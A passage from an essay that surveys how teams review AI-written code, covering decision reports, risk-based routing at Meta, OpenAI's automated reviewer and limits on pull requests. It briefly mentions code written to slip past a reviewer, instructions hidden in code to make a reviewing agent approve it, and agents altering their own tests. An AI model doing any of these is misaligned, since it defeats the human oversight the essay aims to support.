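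*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises the closest experiment, in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more low-severity issues, but the developers did not find more high-severity issues, finish sooner or feel more confident. A report on decisions would probably redirect attention too, so a list of minor choices could do harm even if every item is accurate. But reviewers may respond differently to a report, because it describes choices rather than pointing out faults.

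Faster approval is poor evidence that a description works. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and completion. Only OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists. Developers merged 82.6% of its pull requests, and the median time from opening one to closing or merging it was 0.02 hours (about 72 seconds), which is hardly enough time to read a description and a diff. Many of these developers probably either checked the work before opening the pull request or didn't check it at all.

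Codex's changes were also smaller, and Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association. Another problem is that they measured structure by headings per 1,000 characters, so a long description could have more headings than a short one and still count as less structured.

The person who submits the change can reduce the risk by checking the report first. Willison considers it rude to expect others to read generated text that the author hasn't read and validated. The report can also require some thought from the reviewer. Litt argues in *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026) that people still need to understand the code their agents write, but can do so in ways other than reading diffs line by line. One possibility is a short quiz about the change. A reviewer who can't answer "What happens if the payment company's reply gets lost?"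 has a reason to return to the code. A quiz takes time, though, and an agent that writes the questions may miss the same problems it left out of the report.

### A sample report

The following report is for the payment client. The file names and numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the layout.

> **Retry payments when the connection drops**
>
> **Request:** Stop payments from failing when the network is briefly unavailable. [Original request]
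>
> **Result:** The client now tries each charge up to three times before it reports an error.
>
> **Decisions to check**
>
> 1. **Customers could be charged twice.** If a charge succeeds but the reply gets lost, the client sends it again. This is safe only if the payment company ignores repeats, which nobody has confirmed. *Alternative:* give each charge a unique code. [charge.py, line 88]
> 2. **Payment alerts may stop working.** A new outside library handles the retries and changes the format of error messages. *Alternative:* write the retry code in-house. [requirements.txt, line 14; alerts.py, line 31]
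> 3. **An existing test now expects different behaviour.** It used to require an error after the first failure and now requires one after the third. *Alternative:* keep the old test for charges and retry only requests that don't move money. [test_charge.py, line 52]
>
> **Checked by software on the final version:** 5 files changed, 1 library added, 212 of 212 tests passed. [Output]
>
> **Not tested:** a charge that succeeds when the reply gets lost.
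>
> **Read before submission by:** ________ **Maintained by:** ________
>
> ▸ 9 smaller decisions ▸ Diagram of a repeated charge ▸ Session log

Each part has a specific purpose:

| Part | Reason |
|---|---|
| Request and result | The reviewer learns the purpose before the details and can compare what the developer asked for with what the code does. |
| Consequences in bold | Someone who reads only the bold text still learns about the possible double charge. |
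| Three decisions, the costliest first | More items would compete for attention, and the first is the one that a reviewer can least afford to miss. |
| Alternatives | The reviewer can ask for a specific change. The report doesn't claim that the agent considered these options, because that would be hard to verify. |
| File and line links | The reviewer can check each item quickly. The second item has two links because its cause and its effect are in different files. |
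| Software checks in a separate line | The reviewer doesn't have to take the assistant's word for these facts. |
| "Not tested" | It stops 212 passing tests from giving false reassurance about the first decision. |
| Blank spaces for names | Only a person can take responsibility for having read the code and for maintaining it. |
| Collapsed items | The detail remains available, but the reviewer doesn't have to read it before approving the change. |

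## Deciding which changes need a human reader

A good report makes each change faster to review. A team can also cut review load by sending fewer changes to human reviewers, but a change that looks routine can still contain a decision that someone would have wanted to stop.

### Setting oversight before the work starts

*SCOPE* (Staged Change Oversight with Proportionate Escalation; Greiler, 2026) proposes that before anyone writes a change, the team decide how closely to examine it. The decision depends on risk, which is the harm the change could do if it goes wrong, and alignment need, which is how much the team has to understand the change together, coordinate around it or simply know about it. A change that retries payments is risky. Choosing a library for network requests may carry little risk but a high alignment need, because every later feature will use that library.

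A change then goes through up to four stages:

| Stage | Who does it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial SCOPE Review | Ideally the whole team | The ticket, the specification or the agent's plan, before any code exists |
| Agent Review | AI models and ordinary software checks | The code, which agents may also correct |
| Developer Review | The developer, often with AI help | The code, including problems noticed while steering the agent |
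| Independent Review | Other team members | Whatever a fresh view can add, without repeating earlier checks |

A low-risk change that everyone understands might need only the first two. The team writes its choice in an Oversight Record and can revise it at every stage.

The main weakness is that the team sorts the change before the agent has made its decisions. Someone could reasonably class "retry when the connection drops" as a small fix, and the agent could then write code that charges customers twice. The team can move the change to a stricter stage later, but only if somebody notices the problem. SCOPE could be extended to send a change to Independent Review automatically if software finds a new library or an edited test, or if the agent reports a decision about money.

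Greiler has tried the model with several software teams, who identified many changes that seemed to need only two or three stages. She gives no figures, and a team's opinion that a stage is unnecessary doesn't show what would get through without it. The right amount of review also varies widely. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

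### Risk scores at Meta

Meta automatically sorts code changes by risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that the average developer produced 51% more changes a month. If the two averages cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

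Meta's system, RADAR, approves some changes that no person has read. It works in five steps:

1. **Sort by source.** RADAR separates changes by people from changes by automated tools, because each source has its own rules.
2. **Exclude.** Open-source code, code covered by American financial reporting law and anything that requires an additional review go to a person.
3. **Score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in live software.
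4. **Read.** A language model sorts every edit into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding logging, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security weaknesses. It approves only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Check and merge.** Automated checks run on the change. Changes by automated tools then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

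The risk threshold depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Usual limit on risk |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by fixed rules that someone has approved in advance | No score needed |
| An agent's standard task with a good safety record | Safest 50% |
| Other AI-generated changes | Safest 20% |
| Changes by people | Safest 5% |

Meta's system sets the strictest limit for people, which makes sense because its agents mostly do narrow, repetitive jobs, and each standard task must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. A new feature that a developer writes with an agent's help usually counts as the developer's own change. If it passes, the developer can merge it immediately and a colleague reads it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter check need no human review.

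RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so both rates would probably be lower even if its reviewer did nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random. They don't publish the underlying rates or how often the language model approves a change it should have stopped. An awkwardly worded footnote seems to mean that Meta's experts think a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of the incidents.

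The risk score makes many errors. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents and misses the other 40%. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. This makes the score useful for deciding what to read first, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the rest unread, so RADAR adds the other checks.

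The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. Changes reviewed by people may have taken about four times as long. The paper further claims that relaxing a risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did no harm, but it reports reverts and incidents only for the whole period, so a reader can't compare the rates before and after.

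Incident and revert figures also don't reflect most silent decisions. They stay the same if a reviewer would have preferred a different design but the chosen one never breaks. Some risky decisions may even look safe. RADAR's language model treats "defensive programming additions" as a safe category, and it could mistake retrying a failed payment for one. The model is also supposed to stop changes to business logic that need human judgement, but it would have to recognise that a retry that could charge a customer twice is one of them. A rule that sends all payment code to a person doesn't depend on the model recognising the risk.

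Meta could check this with a random sample. If people read one in a thousand of the merged changes (about 330) and found no decisions they wanted changed, Meta could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the merged changes contained such a decision. A team could check the decisions left out of reports in the same way.

### What OpenAI's reviewer catches

An automated reviewer can also point out problems and leave the approval to a person. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained such a reviewer for Codex. A model told to list everything it suspects will find more faults but raise more false alarms. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real faults the reviewer finds) for higher precision (the share of its comments that are correct). It did so because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, much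 as Google's developers lost confidence in FindBugs.

They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the harm that fixing the fault avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the effort of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further harm if the comment is wrong. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. If fixing the fault would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it is at least 23% likely to be right. A comment about a typo isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because fixing the typo would save less than the 10 minutes spent checking.

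Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz describes comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. She found that the reviewer was right only after investigating for an hour. If fixing a fault saves an hour, an hour of checking cancels out the whole benefit.

Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Repository access plausibly helps with faults that span several files. If one file discards a failed upload and another deletes the local copy, a reviewer that can open both might connect them. But the repository often doesn't show what the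 developer wanted, so the automated reviewer still has to guess.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in OpenAI's cloud service. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments and 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These figures aren't error rates, because an author can follow bad advice or ignore good advice. They also don't show how many serious faults remained in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment. OpenAI tested recall only on faults that people had already confirmed, and the reviewer found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's.

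The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. OpenAI also checks whether the model learns to write code that slips past its own review. So far, Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer is about equally effective on AI-written and human-written code, but they have not measured this directly.

They call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. In her talk, Trębacz reported that people were already starting to do this. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes the general problem of automation bias. People who get recommendations from an automated system are more likely to accept wrong ones and less likely to spot problems the system didn't flag.

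OpenAI saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, though it gives no numbers. But a precise reviewer is a poor safeguard against silent decisions, because it comments only when it is fairly confident that something is wrong, and OpenAI counts comments that misread intentions as false alarms. The reviewer could have good reason not to comment on a payment client that resends charges, since someone might have meant it to do that. A person who takes the lack of comment as approval would then miss the decision too.

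### Concerns that AI reviewers missed

Teams can use AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to tell OpenAI's reviewer what to look for. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested how well AI reviewers review changes to such files. They collected 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, then had people check the concerns that human reviewers had raised. For 446 of the pull requests, they gave three coding agents the full repository as it stood at the time and asked each for a review. Two people judged whether each agent had raised the same concern as the human reviewers.

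| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A command or link won't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The content has no practical value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| It refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All concerns, including other types | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

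All three agents together found 6.9% of the concerns. The misses weren't just fussy remarks, because authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that every agent missed and on 55% of those that at least one agent found. (Both figures are probably too high, since the researchers used the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid.)

The test was strict, since each agent ran only once and got no credit for a valid concern that no person had raised. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters, so a more demanding prompt might have got more out of it. One example of fabrication that Yang and colleagues give is also doubtful. Two agents claimed that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support. It did become that in September 2025, so the agents may only have been wrong about the date of the change.

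The paper's title is much broader than its evidence, which comes from instruction files. These files are prose, with no compiler or tests to show that a rule is wrong, so the results don't carry over to ordinary code. Yang and colleagues themselves cite a code review benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the concerns and four tools together found 41.5%. In another benchmark, the best tool scored 73% to 77%.

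Some silent decisions resemble the concerns that the agents missed. Tests can't show whether a rule should exist, or whether anyone wanted failed uploads discarded. So AI reviewers may be worse at judging such decisions than at finding bugs, though this study can't confirm it.

The findings apply more directly to teams that use standing instructions to settle recurring decisions. Only 28% of the pull requests got a comment evaluating the instruction file. In 69%, the pull request also changed other files, and reviewers often discussed the code but not the instructions. One careless line can affect everything an agent writes afterwards, so a person should always read changes to these files, preferably in a separate pull request.

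### Should people stop reading most changes?

In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new data, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents have made human inspection unnecessary for the vast majority of changes.

Monperrus first argues that agents can achieve every goal of code review at lower cost, including finding defects and spreading knowledge. As evidence on defects, he points out that the best agents solve more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench. But those tasks describe the problem to the agent and use tests to check its solution, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described. He also cites studies in which AI comments were comparable to those of trained reviewers. These are more relevant, but they date from 2022 and 2023 and don't cover decisions that the request left open.

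Agents can explain code on request, but a colleague still has to read the explanation to learn from it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without an agent. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose useful conversations, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace them. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* describes much of the first review as already happening between one developer and an agent, where colleagues don't see it.

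His second claim, that having people review everything agents write is a dead end, has better support. He expects reviewers to approve code because it looks right and the tests pass, and the growing number of approvals without comment at the company studied by He and colleagues fits that prediction. This is a good argument against asking people to review everything, but it doesn't show that an agent would do better on the changes where human judgement matters most. People might review those properly if they had fewer changes to read.

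Finally, Monperrus claims that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, while agents' reviews are, in his words, "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". But an agent can give different reviews of the same change, so its reviews aren't deterministic. He also doesn't estimate what human review still catches, which he would need to weigh against the time spent.

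Because one agent can miss problems, Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change. That helps, but four tools together still missed more than half of the concerns in the benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite. Monperrus admits that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in code to make the reviewing agent approve it. He also argues that teams should settle architecture in design documents, because reviewers of individual changes rarely discuss it. But agents make design decisions while they work, after people have written the documents, and many reviewers told Newman and colleagues that authors now discuss design with them less in advance.

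The practical proposal is milder than the title, since people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Meta's system is based on the same idea, so the disagreement is largely about how many changes count as high-risk and who decides. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a direct reply, accepts that agents can take over line-by-line reading for defects but argues that the review itself is still needed.

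*Is Code Review Dead?*, written by a practitioner, proposes replacing most human inspection with tests and automated checks. It argues that a team that relies on reviewers to check business logic should learn to test before it lets agents write code. It also recommends enforcing fixed rules with ordinary software, which costs far less than an agent. But tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to specify, so they often miss decisions that an agent made without reporting them.

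In a post quoted by *Read the code* (2026), Steve Troughton-Smith calls AI agents "the new compilers" and predicts that programmers will stop reviewing AI-written code, just as they don't generally audit what their compiler produces. *Read the code* replies that compilers are deterministic, so the same input reliably gives correct machine code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) adds that a compiler has to preserve the program's meaning.

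Preserving meaning matters more than determinism, because an agent that always re-sent charges would be predictable but still wrong. An agent has to choose behaviour, so its code is more like source code, which programmers read, than machine code, which they don't. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* agrees that agents aren't compilers, partly because agents may alter their own tests. But it does draw one lesson from compilers, which is that people who can't inspect everything may have to get their assurance from somewhere else. For an agent's decisions, that could mean approving the plan, testing the result and reading a short report.

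### Limiting how many changes arrive

Besides routing the changes they receive, open-source projects can restrict which ones come in. Apache DataFusion, a database query engine written largely by volunteers, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026) explains in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that people used to show commitment by putting substantial effort into a pull request, so maintainers felt they owed them a careful review. Now someone can produce a pull request with a short prompt, and one account opened 12 in under three hours.

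The project made several changes:

- Contributors without permission to edit the code directly can have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close others more quickly.
- If a very prolific author ignores comments, or answers them with unedited AI output, maintainers close the pull request.
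- Automated tests run on the contributor's own allowance of computing time. Before this, some tests waited more than seven hours to start.

The limit of three makes contributors choose the changes that matter most to them, which they can judge better than a reviewer can. Meta similarly caps how many changes each of its agents' standard tasks can merge in a day. A company could also set a limit for each developer, though it would conflict with a target like doubling the number of merged pull requests.

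Lamb also sends more changes back, including some that an agent has approved. He still sees a lot of AI-written code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. In one case, a change in behaviour was hard to check because the first version changed more than 1,200 lines. After several rounds of requests, the author reduced it to 191 lines that made the change clear. This took a reviewer's time, but later readers have about a sixth as much code to read.

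These measures may have slowed the growth, but Lamb offers no comparison that would show it. In December the number of open pull requests was still rising, and he didn't expect that to change.
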